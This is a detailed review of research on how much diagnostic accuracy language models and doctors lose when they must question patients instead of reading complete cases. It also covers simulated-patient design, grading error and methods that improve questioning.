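Giving the patient's diagnosis to the model that invents the test results made almost no difference. Its results contained too little information, and this was a bigger problem than leaking the answer, which benchmark designers often worry about. A diagnosing model that orders the right blood test would often learn less from it than a doctor would.

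In one analysis, though, invented results helped. On 175 cases of diseases that doctors usually diagnose with blood and urine tests, a model's top five diagnoses included the right disease 8 percentage points more often with invented results than with real ones. The researchers suspect the invented results were too typical. When a patient's real result was normal despite a disease that usually makes it abnormal, the model inventing the results replaced it with the textbook abnormality 61% of the time. The analysis was small and exploratory, so it shows only that invented results can sometimes make a case easier.

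### Simulated patients compared with people

The most direct check would be to have the same model question real patients and simulated ones with the same diseases, then compare its accuracy. The available comparisons are less direct.

*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* compared conversations in which three physicians played patients with conversations in which several language models did. GPT-4o came closest to the physicians on all four measures, and its conversations were similar to theirs in structure and efficiency. But a physician playing a patient knows which details matter and may answer more clearly than someone who is ill and worried.

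Mohammadi and colleagues kept the interviewers constant and changed the patient. Two psychology experts interviewed two simulated versions of each of 30 psychiatric cases. One version received the raw case and an instruction to play the role, which is a simple and common design. The other received a structured profile that the researchers' system had generated from the case. The experts' first diagnosis was right for 24 of the 30 raw-case patients and 29 of the 30 profile-based patients. They noticed at least one error in 16 interviews with the raw-case patients and in 4 with the profile-based patients.

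With only 30 cases, the difference of five could be chance. If it is real, a poorly built simulated patient can lower even a human expert's accuracy by 17 percentage points. The better result shows at most that the experts could diagnose the profiled patients more easily, not that these patients were more realistic, since neither version was a real patient. The experts did, however, rate the profiled patients as more realistic.

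The designers' choices still matter when people play the patients. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists played the patients and followed rules about which facts to withhold until they were asked a good enough question. The researchers chose psychiatrists over lay actors because the players had to judge the questions during the conversation. A stricter or more lenient player would change what the model learns, just as a different simulator would.

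More often, researchers have clinicians check the simulated dialogues. In *ClinDEF* (2025), five clinicians each reviewed the same 200 simulated cases for leaked diagnoses and for answers that didn't fit the disease. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 32 conversations and judged about 94% of the simulated patient's turns plausible for a real patient.

These checks can catch a patient who invents symptoms, but they barely test whether the patient reveals the right amount. The physicians reviewing *GPAgentBench-2K* had to mark any turn without clinical information as consistent with the record, so a patient who answered every question with "I'm not sure" would get a perfect consistency score.

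### Grading errors and partly correct answers

Graders make mistakes in both formats, so their errors partly cancel in the subtraction. Suppose a grader accepts a share $s$ of the correct diagnoses and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy is $sp + f(1-p)$, and with the same error rates in both formats:

$$\text{measured gap} = (s - f) \times \text{true gap}$$

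If a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones in both formats, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 18. Random grading errors therefore make the gap look slightly smaller. But the error rates may differ between formats. Suppose the true accuracies are 80% with the full case and 60% after an interview, and the grader accepts only 90% of correct diagnoses after an interview, perhaps because they are less precisely worded. With the other error rates unchanged, the measured gap would be 21 points.

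Few studies check whether their grader is equally accurate on vignettes and conversations. Johri and colleagues checked theirs only on answers from vignettes, and Mohamed and colleagues checked theirs only on a sample of conversations.

Physicians don't always agree with each other, which limits how closely any grader can match them. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests how well models explain discharge instructions to patients. On one set of its ratings, the grader's agreement with physicians was 0.60 and physicians' agreement with each other was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement may be higher for diagnosis, because deciding whether two names refer to the same disease is probably easier than judging an explanation.

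How a test scores partly correct answers can matter far more than grading errors. In VivaBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was about half as large when partly correct answers received credit as when only exact answers did.

Neither measure shows how serious an error is. Chouayfati and colleagues propose measuring how far apart two diagnoses are in ICD-10. Calling a heart attack by a slightly too general name would then count as a small error, while mistaking giant cell arteritis for tension headache would count as a large one because ICD-10 lists them in different chapters.

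### Which features widen the gap?

The table shows the likely direction of each effect. Most of the sizes are unknown, and they would differ from test to test.

| Feature of the test | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
| Hindsight details in the full case that the model must ask for in conversation | Widens |
| Opening message that contains the main clues | Narrows |
| Opening complaint chosen at random | Widens |
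| Case memorized in training | Probably widens, but unmeasured |
| Patient who volunteers facts | Narrows |
| Terse, vague or mistaken patient | Widens |
| Patient who misses parts of a multi-part question | Widens |
| False denials and false normal results | Widens |
| Tests reported as unavailable | Widens slightly, by using up turns |
| Invented test results | Either, depending on how typical they are |
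| Equal grading errors in both formats | Narrows slightly |
| Credit for partly correct answers | Narrowed it by 16 points for one model in VivaBench |

Most of the features that affect the gap in *Hx2Dx* widen it, such as the terse patient and the decisive test results in the full cases, though giving credit for partly correct answers probably narrows it. In MedRoundsQA, the models received the test results at the start, which should have narrowed the gap considerably, yet every model still lost at least 13 points.

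## Do doctors lose accuracy too when they must ask?

Doctors also diagnose less accurately when they have to ask for the facts. In the closest human equivalent of the conversation gap, *Teaching Diagnostic Skills* (Nendaz, Raetzo and colleagues, 2000), general internists were right every time when they read a vignette, but only 59% of the time when they started from the patient's complaint. That 41-point drop is larger than most of the gaps in language models. However, the study used only two cases, and no study covered here has tested doctors and models in both formats on the same cases.

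Testing doctors on the same cases in both formats would show how much of the model's loss comes from the difficulty of the task. Suppose a model gets 80% of the cases right from the full text and 60% in conversation. If good doctors also fell from 80% to 60%, the facts may be hard to obtain by asking. If the doctors fell only to 75%, most of the model's loss would be avoidable, because a competent interviewer could have obtained most of the necessary facts. Equal losses could still have different causes. For instance, doctors might ask good questions but stop asking too early, while the model asks poor ones.

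### Who has tested doctors in both formats?

None of the studies that measured a conversation gap in language models reports doctors' accuracy both when they read the full case and when they must question a patient. The two dermatologists in CRAFT-MD only read vignettes, and the physicians in AgentClinic worked in the simulated clinic.

This comparison is harder to make with doctors than with models, partly because a doctor can't read a complete case and then interview the same patient with no memory of it, as a model can. Researchers therefore have to compare different doctors, or give each doctor some cases to read and others to investigate.

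Nendaz and colleagues tested each format on a different group of people. They recruited 155 medical students, residents (doctors training in a specialty) and general internists at teaching sessions, and used two cases from real patient files. The 64 participants in the vignette group read a short summary and listed three possible diagnoses, but only the first counted. The other 91 read one sentence stating the patient's complaint. They wrote down one request at a time for history, examination findings or test results, and an investigator answered each from the patient's chart. Participants could continue for as long as they liked.

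In the first case, a 26-year-old man was coughing up blood. Readers of the vignette also learned that he had lost 10 kilograms, that his testicles were moderately asymmetrical and that an X-ray showed nodules in both lungs. He had testicular cancer that had spread to his lungs. A doctor who knows only about the cough has to think of examining his testicles. The second patient, a 22-year-old woman, had a cough caused by chronic sinusitis.

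The table shows accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points.

| Group | Vignette | Complaint, then requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| Residents | 81 | 47 | 34 |
| General internists | 100 | 59 | 41 |
| Everyone | 72 | 44 | 28 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The loss in accuracy is probably larger than the overall gap of 28 points, because internists made up a larger share of the group that had to ask (39 of 91) than of the group that read the vignette (21 of 64).

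Several features of the study make the internists' gap look large. The researchers had checked that each vignette pointed to a single diagnosis, which helps explain the perfect score. They also counted a missing diagnosis as wrong, and many internists stopped without giving one. They often "admitted" the man to the hospital once they knew his lungs were badly affected, and they "referred" the woman to a specialist after ruling out anything serious. Both decisions might be sensible in practice. The researchers also don't describe randomly assigning internists to the two formats, so the groups may have differed in ability.

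### Plenty of facts, but not the decisive ones

The participants who had to ask obtained more facts than the vignettes contained, averaging 19 in the first case, where the vignette had 12, and 22 in the second, where it had 11. But they found only about half of the facts in the vignettes. They found an average of 2.3 of the 3 facts that independent internists had marked as critical in the first case, and 2.4 of the 5 in the second.

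Participants who reached the right diagnosis had found 2.9 critical facts on average, and the others 2.0. Nendaz and colleagues conclude that the errors came mainly from failing to gather the right facts. As with models, the cause could also run the other way. A doctor who already suspects testicular cancer will examine the testicles, and the researchers accept that participants may have missed the facts because they lacked the right hypothesis. More experienced participants collected no more facts than students did but were right far more often.

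Gruppen, Wolf and Billi (1991), in *Information Gathering and Integration as Sources of Error in Diagnostic Decision Making*, more directly separated the skill of choosing information from that of interpreting it. In two experiments, physicians either chose a limited amount of information before making a diagnosis, or received all the information and only had to interpret it. They often failed to recognize which information was most useful, but their diagnoses largely agreed with formal calculations from the same data.

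The physicians sometimes relied on facts that had little or no diagnostic value, like the answer to the sleep question in the headache example. Ravenda and colleagues describe a similar weakness in models.

Asking more questions doesn't reliably make doctors more accurate either. Nendaz, in *Beyond clinical experience*, concludes that thorough data collection shouldn't be considered an especially good way to reach the right diagnosis.

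### How early do doctors think of the right disease?

Elstein explains in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* that research on how doctors reason began by describing how expert physicians solve problems, with the aim of improving teaching. In a 1982 study of general practitioners by Barrows and colleagues, cited by Nendaz and colleagues, having the right hypothesis early improved the final diagnosis.

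Doctors in ordinary practice often have that advantage. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) examined 119 primary care visits. In 78% of them, the physician thought of the correct diagnosis from the main complaint alone, and in another 16% from the history. Physical examination and rapid laboratory tests rarely suggested the correct diagnosis but were more useful for ruling out alternatives.

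*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1992 study by Peterson and colleagues for the claim that the patient's history alone leads to 60–80% of diagnoses in some settings. This suggests that doctors can diagnose many ordinary cases from a good interview, without tests.

These figures don't mean that doctors would get 78% of test cases right from the first sentence, because thinking of a disease is easier than choosing it as the final diagnosis. A doctor can consider several diseases at once. The patients were also ordinary primary care patients, many of whose complaints have a common and fairly obvious cause, while exam questions and published case reports often feature diseases that the complaint doesn't suggest. A doctor's conversation gap would therefore probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic than on the cases researchers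 use to test models.

### The doctors in Sequential Diagnosis

The best-known comparison between doctors and models that must ask for information, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), used especially hard cases. It turned 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step investigations. The doctor or model started with two or three sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to name a disease. A language model that had the full case answered in clinical language and made up plausible results for tests the case didn't mention.

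The researchers recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years of experience, to work on the 56 newest cases. The doctors completed 36 cases each on average. Per case, they asked an average of 6.6 questions, ordered 7.2 tests and spent 11.8 minutes. They diagnosed 19.9% of the cases correctly, and the best doctor diagnosed 41%. On the full set of 304 cases, GPT-4o scored 49.3%, o3 scored 78.6%, and an orchestrated system that Nori and colleagues built on o3 scored slightly higher. The models generally did better on the 56 newest cases than on the full set, so the doctors' cases were not unusually hard for models.

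Grading errors probably don't explain the doctors' low score. When the researchers' own physicians regraded 56 of the doctors' diagnoses, their grades closely matched the automatic grader's (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The conditions did put the doctors at a disadvantage, as Nori and colleagues partly acknowledge:

- **No specialists took part.** Seventeen of the doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. In practice, they would have referred many of these patients.
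- **The doctors couldn't look anything up.** The researchers banned search engines, language models and other online medical sources, partly because the published cases are online. Real doctors also consult colleagues and textbooks.
- **They may have hurried.** They had no time limit for a case, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible.

The ban on searching may have mattered less than it seems. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), clinicians read complete cases from the same journal series and listed possible diagnoses. Raters gave the lists a mean appropriateness score of 3.74 when the clinicians worked unaided and 3.80 when they could search, compared with 4.34 for the study's language model. But the raters scored whole lists, so searching could still have improved the doctors' first choices.

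The same study suggests that the doctors in Sequential Diagnosis would have done poorly even with the full text. Its unaided clinicians read complete cases and included the right disease among their first ten guesses only 33.6% of the time. If this also held for the doctors in Sequential Diagnosis, their accuracy with a single guess would be at most 33.6% from the full text, and having to ask questions would have lowered it by at most about 14 points. This limit is rough because the two studies differed in their clinicians, cases and grading.

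A small gap of this kind wouldn't show that the doctors were good at asking, because they would have had little accuracy to lose, like Phi-4 in MedRoundsQA. Nori and colleagues also didn't give the models the complete cases, so their results don't include a conversation gap for doctors or models. o3 was much better than generalists at the whole task under these rules, but the results don't show whether it asked better questions or knew more about rare diseases.

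### A model reads the doctors' interviews

Tu and colleagues came closer to comparing the questions themselves. They tested AMIE, an older Google language model (PaLM 2) with further training for medical conversations. In each of 159 scenarios, a trained actor playing the patient had two text chats of at most 20 minutes each, one with AMIE and the other with one of 20 primary care doctors. AMIE then listed possible diagnoses from its own chat and, separately, from the doctor's.

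AMIE diagnosed about equally well from the doctors' conversations and from its own, which suggests that the doctors had not obtained much more useful information than AMIE had. Tu and colleagues call the results "markedly similar" but show the accuracies only in a graph. The earlier version of the study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), found the same on 149 scenarios. In both versions, AMIE's lists of diagnoses were significantly more accurate than the doctors' own, even when AMIE worked from the doctors' conversations.

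The researchers also cut the conversations short at various points and had AMIE diagnose from what remained. Its accuracy leveled off within the first ten turns, whether AMIE or a doctor had asked the questions.

Tu and colleagues conclude that AMIE was about as good as the doctors at obtaining information and better at interpreting it. That is a reasonable reading, but it applies to doctors who had to interview by typing, which they rarely do. They might have learned more in person or by telephone, and the patient's face or tone of voice might also have helped.

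Two sets of conversations can be equally useful to AMIE and still both leave out important facts. AMIE never diagnosed these patients from the complete scenarios, so we don't know how much accuracy it lost by relying on either set. The complete scenarios might have raised its score by 20 points over either set, which would mean that both AMIE and the doctors had missed important facts, or by only 2 points, which would mean that both had found nearly everything that mattered.

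The grading adds some uncertainty because another language model, Med-PaLM 2, graded the diagnoses in the 2024 version of this comparison. Its grading gave similar overall results to grading by specialist physicians, although the accuracies differed slightly. The researchers also didn't ask doctors to diagnose from AMIE's conversations, so we don't know whether its questions were as useful to a human.

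The result also contrasts with the transfer experiment in *Hx2Dx*, where most models clearly improved when given GLM's interviews. AMIE had special training in medical interviews, and its scenarios didn't require ordering tests, so its result doesn't show that general-purpose models question patients as well as doctors do.

### Doctors who know what to ask but don't ask it

Other studies compare the same doctors in a test and in their own clinics. Researchers send standardized patients, people trained to present a fixed case, to visit the doctors without revealing that they aren't real patients. They also test the doctors openly on the same case, using what they call a vignette. In most of these studies, the vignette is a role-played or computerized visit in which the doctor still has to ask for the facts. The difference between the two scores therefore shows what changes when doctors don't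 know they're being tested, rather than a conversation gap.

In the United States, doctors did slightly better with unannounced standardized patients than on vignettes. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) scored 20 physicians on eight cases by the share of recommended steps they carried out, from taking the history to treatment. They averaged 76.2% with the patients and 71.0% on the vignettes. A larger study of 116 physicians, led by John Peabody, found nearly the same difference, 73% versus 68%, according to UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004).

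Studies in China and India found large differences in the opposite direction, which researchers call the "know-do gap". In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017) sent standardized patients with a cough and fever to village clinics, township health centers and county hospitals. The patients revealed the night sweats and weight loss typical of tuberculosis only if the provider asked the right questions. Providers handled 41% of the 274 visits correctly, meaning they at least referred the patient or recommended a chest X-ray or sputum test. Correct handling was 45 percentage points higher when an interviewer openly played the same patient.

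*Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) reports an even larger difference in Delhi, where providers recommended suitable tests 62 percentage points more often in the open test than with the unannounced patients.

These measures count referrals or tests, not correct diagnoses. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured diagnosis in rural Sichuan in *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*. The table shows the percentage of diagnoses that were correct.

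| Disease and provider | Open test | Unannounced patient |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, township health centers | 48.2 | 2.1 |
| Type 2 diabetes, village clinics | 28.2 | 6.8 |
| Angina, township health centers | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| Angina, village clinics | 14.7 | 12.8 |

Providers took poorer histories and examined less thoroughly with both kinds of unannounced patient, but their accuracy fell only for diabetes. One possible reason is that the unannounced patients had instructions to avoid invasive procedures. If those included blood tests, providers would have had trouble confirming diabetes. In the open test, by contrast, the interviewer complied with every request.

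Lack of skill can't explain most of a know-do gap, because the same providers did better on the same case when they knew it was a test. They may have been short of time or made less effort when they thought nobody was checking. Money may also play a part, since Sylvia and colleagues note that Chinese clinics had earned income from selling drugs. Providers prescribed antibiotics 24 percentage points more often to the unannounced patients than in the open test.

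Equipment could matter too. In the study *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, interviewers told providers to assume they had every diagnostic tool they needed, though their own clinics may have lacked some of them.

Most of these reasons don't apply to a language model in a benchmark. It has no other patients waiting and earns nothing from prescriptions. If it stops after three questions with most of its allowed turns left, the cause must be something else, such as its training, its instructions or overconfidence in its first diagnosis.

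## How much of the gap can better questioning close?

Better questioning closes part of the conversation gap, but less than the headline results suggest. In the clearest comparison, changing only how GPT-4o chose its questions closed 29% of its gap. Most systems designed to improve questioning also change how the model reaches its diagnosis, so their total gains don't show how much the questions contributed.

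These systems can still serve as experiments. If accuracy rises when only the questions change, poor questions caused part of the gap. Few experiments are as strict as the one *ALFA* (2025) describes, which replaces only the part of a system that writes the questions and keeps the parts that decide when to stop asking and what to diagnose.

### Letting models decide whether to ask

*MediQ*, an early attempt by Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), turned multiple-choice cases from MedQA and CRAFT-MD into interviews. The models, all now outdated, received the patient's age, sex and complaint, along with the answer options. At each turn, they could question the patient or choose an answer.

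Simply giving the models this choice lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3%, in relative terms, compared with answering from the same opening information without being able to ask questions. In most cases they asked no questions. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked for facts that the case file didn't contain. Removing GPT-3.5's repeated questions and rewriting its conversations as paragraphs raised its accuracy by 5.7 points, to slightly above its score when it couldn't ask questions. Its questions had therefore obtained some useful facts, but it had used them poorly.

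Li and colleagues then divided the decision into steps:

1. The model writes a first assessment of the case and notes what information is missing.
2. It explains whether it knows enough to answer and rates its confidence on a five-point scale.
3. If its confidence is too low, it asks one question, guided by that explanation, and returns to step 2 with the reply.
4. Once its confidence is high enough, it chooses an answer.

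The best version repeated the confidence rating three times and took the average. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on the MedQA cases.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Opening information, no questions allowed | 45.6 |
| Free to ask or answer | 42.2 |
| Best confidence check | 50.2 |
| Full case | 55.8 |

Li and colleagues report closing 51.2% of the gap between the score with no questions asked and the score with the full case, although the accuracies in the table give 45%. The same result closes 59% of the gap if the starting point is instead the 42.2% that GPT-3.5 scored when it was free to ask questions. A reported share of the gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the starting score is given.

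The improvement came from asking more questions as well as better ones. With the same question writer, raising only the confidence required to answer made the interviews longer and increased accuracy. Accuracy also rose when the question writer was given the model's explanation of what information was still missing.

### Choosing questions by expected information gain

*MedClarify* describes a system that tries to ask the most informative question at each turn:

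1. It lists five possible diagnoses and gives each a confidence score.
2. It writes several candidate questions. Most aim to separate the leading diagnosis from one of the others, and one looks for diseases that aren't on the list.
3. For each question, it produces two new lists of diagnoses, one assuming that the patient says yes and the other assuming no.
4. It scores the questions, asks the best one, and updates the probability of each disease after the reply.

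Information gain has half the weight in the score. The other half favors questions whose two possible answers lead to unrelated diseases and questions that keep several diseases under consideration. The interview ends after ten questions, or earlier if one diagnosis is far ahead.

The system calculates information gain with a shortcut:

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(D \mid h) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(D \mid h, \text{yes}) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(D \mid h, \text{no})$$

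The standard formula weights each answer by its probability, but this shortcut treats yes and no as equally likely. It therefore overrates questions where a yes is unlikely but would settle the diagnosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients with arteritis and none with tension headache would say yes to "Have you suddenly lost sight in one eye?" If the two diseases are equally likely, the chance of a yes is only 5%. The expected information gain is about 0.05 bits, but the shortcut gives 0.50, almost as much as the 0.53 bits for the question about jaw ache.

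The researchers tested the system on 469 cases, using Llama 3.3 70B. The model started with the patient's demographic details and main symptom. A simpler comparison system used the same model but asked the first question it generated for ruling out a diagnosis. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Cases | No questions | Simple questioning | MedClarify | Full case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Image Challenge | 8.7 | 28.0 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
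| MediQ | 26.0 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| MedQA | 15.2 | 44.3 | 48.4 | 49.9 |

Averaged over the three sets, MedClarify was 5.7 points more accurate than simple questioning, closing about 72% of the gap between simple questioning and reading the full case. The paper's headline gain of about 27 points is relative to asking nothing, and simple questioning alone accounts for 21 of those points.

Longer interviews don't explain the 5.7 points, since MedClarify asked fewer questions than the simpler system, averaging 8.96 against 9.81. But MedClarify used more computation, because it worked out the consequences of both answers to every candidate question. It also combined each new reply with its earlier probabilities using Bayes' rule, which the simpler system didn't do. Updating this way could improve the diagnosis even if the questions were no better.

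The gain was smaller with a stronger model. On the MediQ cases, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 50.4%, or about three more correct diagnoses out of 129. The simulated patients gave clear answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the system may do worse with real people, who are often vague or contradict themselves.

### Dividing the consultation among agents

Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*, report closing 52.3% of the gap to full information. Their baseline was already an interviewer: one agent questioned the patient, and another listed three possible diagnoses after each turn. The interview stopped when a diagnosis reached 95% confidence, or after 20 turns. On 4,421 cases without answer options, GPT-4o scored 47.1% with this baseline, 57.4% with the complete MeDxAgent system and 66.8% when it read the full case. The reported share is correct:

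$$\frac{57.4 - 47.1}{66.8 - 47.1} = \frac{10.3}{19.7} \approx 52.3\%$$

A MeDxAgent consultation works as follows:

1. The question agent asks for the patient's age and sex.
2. Until turn 10, it asks broad questions, guided by another agent that lists important missing information. A summarizer condenses the conversation after each turn.
3. From turn 10, ten agents acting as a generalist and nine specialists propose diagnoses. A medical database adds diseases that match the symptoms.
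4. A selector reduces the proposals to three, and the next questions try to distinguish between them.

The researchers built the system up in stages, which helps separate the effect of better questions from the effect of better diagnosis. Each row in the table adds to the row above it.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Turns per case |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.1 | 16.3 |
| Asks age and sex first, and plans for the turns left | 51.7 | 16.2 |
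| Asks questions to separate the leading diagnoses from turn 10 | 52.8 | 16.0 |
| Diagnoses from a summary of the conversation | 54.9 | 19.2 |
| Uses all the agents | 57.4 | 19.2 |

The first two additions changed only how the system chose its questions. They raised accuracy by 5.7 points, closing 29% of the gap, without using more turns. The other 4.6 points came from additions that affected the diagnosis as well as the questions. Extra turns alone probably contributed little, because the second version in the table barely changed in accuracy (51.6%) when it had to use all 20 turns.

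Even the 5.7 points may overstate what better questions could achieve in other tests. Asking for age and sex first raised accuracy by 2.7 points on its own, but many conversational tests, including *Hx2Dx*, give the model this information at the start.

The timing of narrow questions also mattered. When the system began asking questions to distinguish between its leading diagnoses at turn 2 instead of turn 10, accuracy fell to 34.7%, well below the baseline. This fits the warning in *Clinical Methods* about testing a specific hypothesis too early. At turn 2, the system knew so little that the right disease was probably often missing from its list.

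On the CRAFT-MD cases, MeDxAgent scored 66.5% in conversation, while GPT-4o scored 65.5% from the full text, so the full-case score isn't a true ceiling for the complete system. GPT-4o read the full case without MeDxAgent's specialists or database. With them, it might have scored higher, and MeDxAgent would then have closed less than 52.3% of the gap.

The case files also limit what better questions can achieve. The simulated patient answered "I don't know" in about 60% of turns, usually because the file didn't contain the answer. Versions of the system that received fewer such replies tended to be more accurate.

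MeDxAgent helped other models much less, raising Grok 4.1 from 51.5% to 53.8% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 51.5% to 54.5%. Their full-case scores averaged 65.1% and 69.3%, so the system closed about 17% of each model's gap. DeepSeek's gap of almost 18 points was nearly as large as GPT-4o's, which weakens Sanghvi and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4o gained more because it had more room to improve. On the published case reports in the collection, both Grok and DeepSeek did worse with MeDxAgent than with the baseline.

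Some of the benefit carried over to a different test. Under VivaBench's rules, MeDxAgent raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 35.0% to 43.5%, a gain equal to about a quarter of the 34-point gap that Chiu and colleagues measured for the same model.

### Weighing a request against its cost

MedClarify assigns every question the same cost, but a doctor would order a blood test more readily than a biopsy. The orchestrated system that Nori and colleagues built for Sequential Diagnosis considers cost. In it, a language model plays a panel of doctors with different jobs. The panel keeps a ranked list of diseases, proposes questions and tests that would distinguish between them, challenges the leading diagnosis and objects to tests that cost too much for what they might reveal. It then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

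The table shows the results. The costs are estimated medical costs per case and don't include computing.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| Orchestrated, lower cost | 79.9 | $2,397 |
| Orchestrated, higher accuracy | 85.5 | $7,184 |

At the lower-cost setting, the system was about as accurate as o3 alone for less than a third of the cost. This is good evidence that o3 could choose its tests better, since much of what it ordered seems to have been unnecessary or replaceable by something cheaper. However, such choices waste money without necessarily lowering accuracy.

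At the higher-accuracy setting, the system was 6.9 points more accurate than o3 alone while spending slightly less on care, so a larger testing budget can't explain the gain. But the panel also uses more computation to debate the diagnosis, which could improve accuracy even with the same evidence. The orchestration raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, but without full-case scores we can't tell how much of the gap between questioning a patient and reading the full case it closed.

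### Rewarding each turn and the final diagnosis

The systems described so far give an existing model new instructions or divide its work. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to interview patients. In this method, a model practices many conversations and learns to repeat whatever earns a high reward.

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor-R1*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to interview simulated patients for up to ten turns. They rewarded both its conduct during the interview and its diagnosis at the end:

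- **After each turn:** another model scores the message on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy, empathy and how well it gathers information. An unsafe message earns −1, and one with poor reasoning or a medical error earns −0.75. Any other message earns a weighted average of the eight scores.
- **At the end:** a correct diagnosis earns 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

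Information gathering accounts for only about 13% of the weight in the turn score, so this reward is only partly for asking good questions. The trained model can also look up examples from earlier conversations that earned high rewards.

The researchers tested Doctor-R1 on MAQuE, the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, whose simulated patients differ from those used in training.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Coverage score (0–100) |
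|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49 | 33.5 |
| Trained without the turn reward | 52 | 36.1 |
| Trained without earlier examples | 56 | 34.5 |
| Complete Doctor-R1 | 60 | 38.5 |

Without the turn reward, the gain from training was 3 points instead of 11. But that reward also covers reasoning and medical accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better questions. All the accuracies in the study's MAQuE results are whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 100 cases, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

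Training also raised the model's accuracy on 200 MedQA questions, which require no interview, from 63.5% to 83.5%, so much of its improvement in conversation may have come from better medical reasoning. Lai and colleagues don't report its accuracy when given complete MAQuE case files. If that also rose by 20 points, the gap between that accuracy and its accuracy in conversation would have grown by 9 points, even though the model became better at interviewing patients.

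Accuracy by turn gives another reason for doubt. Doctor-R1's accuracy rose from 36% at the first turn to 58% at the fifth, a gain of 22 points. Over the same turns, GPT-4.1 gained 21 points and Baichuan-M2, a larger medical model, gained 27. Doctor-R1 was the most accurate of the three at both turns, but it didn't gain unusually much from the interview itself.

Two physicians and five people without medical training judged Doctor-R1's conversations favorably. They rated finished conversations, however, and didn't take part as patients.

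### Learning from hospital records

In *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of better questions from that of better diagnosis. They added two small neural networks to Qwen 2.5 72B and trained them on records from a Chinese hospital and an American intensive care unit. One network chooses the topic of the next question, and the other estimates the probability of each disease. The language model phrases the question and interprets the patient's reply.

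In training, the questioning network received this reward after each turn:

$$R_t = -\lambda + S_t + \sum_j \left|\hat{y}_j^{\,t} - \hat{y}_j^{\,t-1}\right|$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty for using a turn, and $S_t$ is a weighted count of the symptoms that the question newly confirmed or ruled out. The last term measures how much the reply changed the estimated probability $\hat{y}_j$ of each disease $j$. The reward does not depend on whether the final diagnosis is correct, so a question can earn a reward for moving the estimate toward the wrong disease. The researchers trained the diagnosis network separately, using the diagnoses in the hospital records.

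To find out where the improvement came from, Sun and colleagues gave the trained system's interviews to plain Qwen 2.5 and asked it to diagnose. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the first diagnosis was correct after ten questions.

| Questions asked by | Diagnosis made by | Chinese hospital | American intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 | 34 | 23 |
| Trained system | Qwen 2.5 | 37 | 24 |
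| Trained system | Trained system | 49 | 31 |

Better questions account for 3 of the 15 points gained on the Chinese cases (20%) and 1 of the 8 gained on the American ones (13%). Sun and colleagues put the share at about 25%, which is closer to the shares when a case counts as correct if the right diagnosis is among the first five (28% and 19%). The trained diagnosis network provided most of the improvement. Asking 20 questions instead of 10 raised the trained system's accuracy by only about one point.

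These shares are much smaller than the 65% to 71% of lost accuracy that the weakest models in *Hx2Dx* recovered when they received GLM's interviews. However, these are shares of the gain from training, while the *Hx2Dx* figures are shares of the conversation gap. GLM's interviews also included test results, whereas the trained system asked only about the patient's history.

For a final diagnosis, the researchers gave the trained system's ten most likely diseases to DeepSeek R1, which then asked up to ten more questions, including some about tests. This combination scored 42% on the Chinese cases and 36% on the American ones. The gap nearly disappeared, since DeepSeek R1 scored 39% and 38% when it read the complete records. But the combined system had also learned from records at the same hospitals, which DeepSeek R1 alone had not, so the comparison doesn't show that the interviews obtained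 nearly all the useful facts.

On the Chinese cases, the final score of 42% was lower than the 49% the trained system had reached before DeepSeek R1 took over. The diagnosis network may have learned which diseases that hospital's doctors usually record, an advantage DeepSeek R1 lacked.

A further test ran each system on patients from the other hospital, using the Chinese hospital's most serious cases to match the American intensive care patients. The system trained on American records got 38% of the Chinese cases right, about the same as the 37% for Qwen 2.5 without training. The system trained on Chinese cases got 18% of the American ones right, compared with 23% for Llama 3.3 without training.
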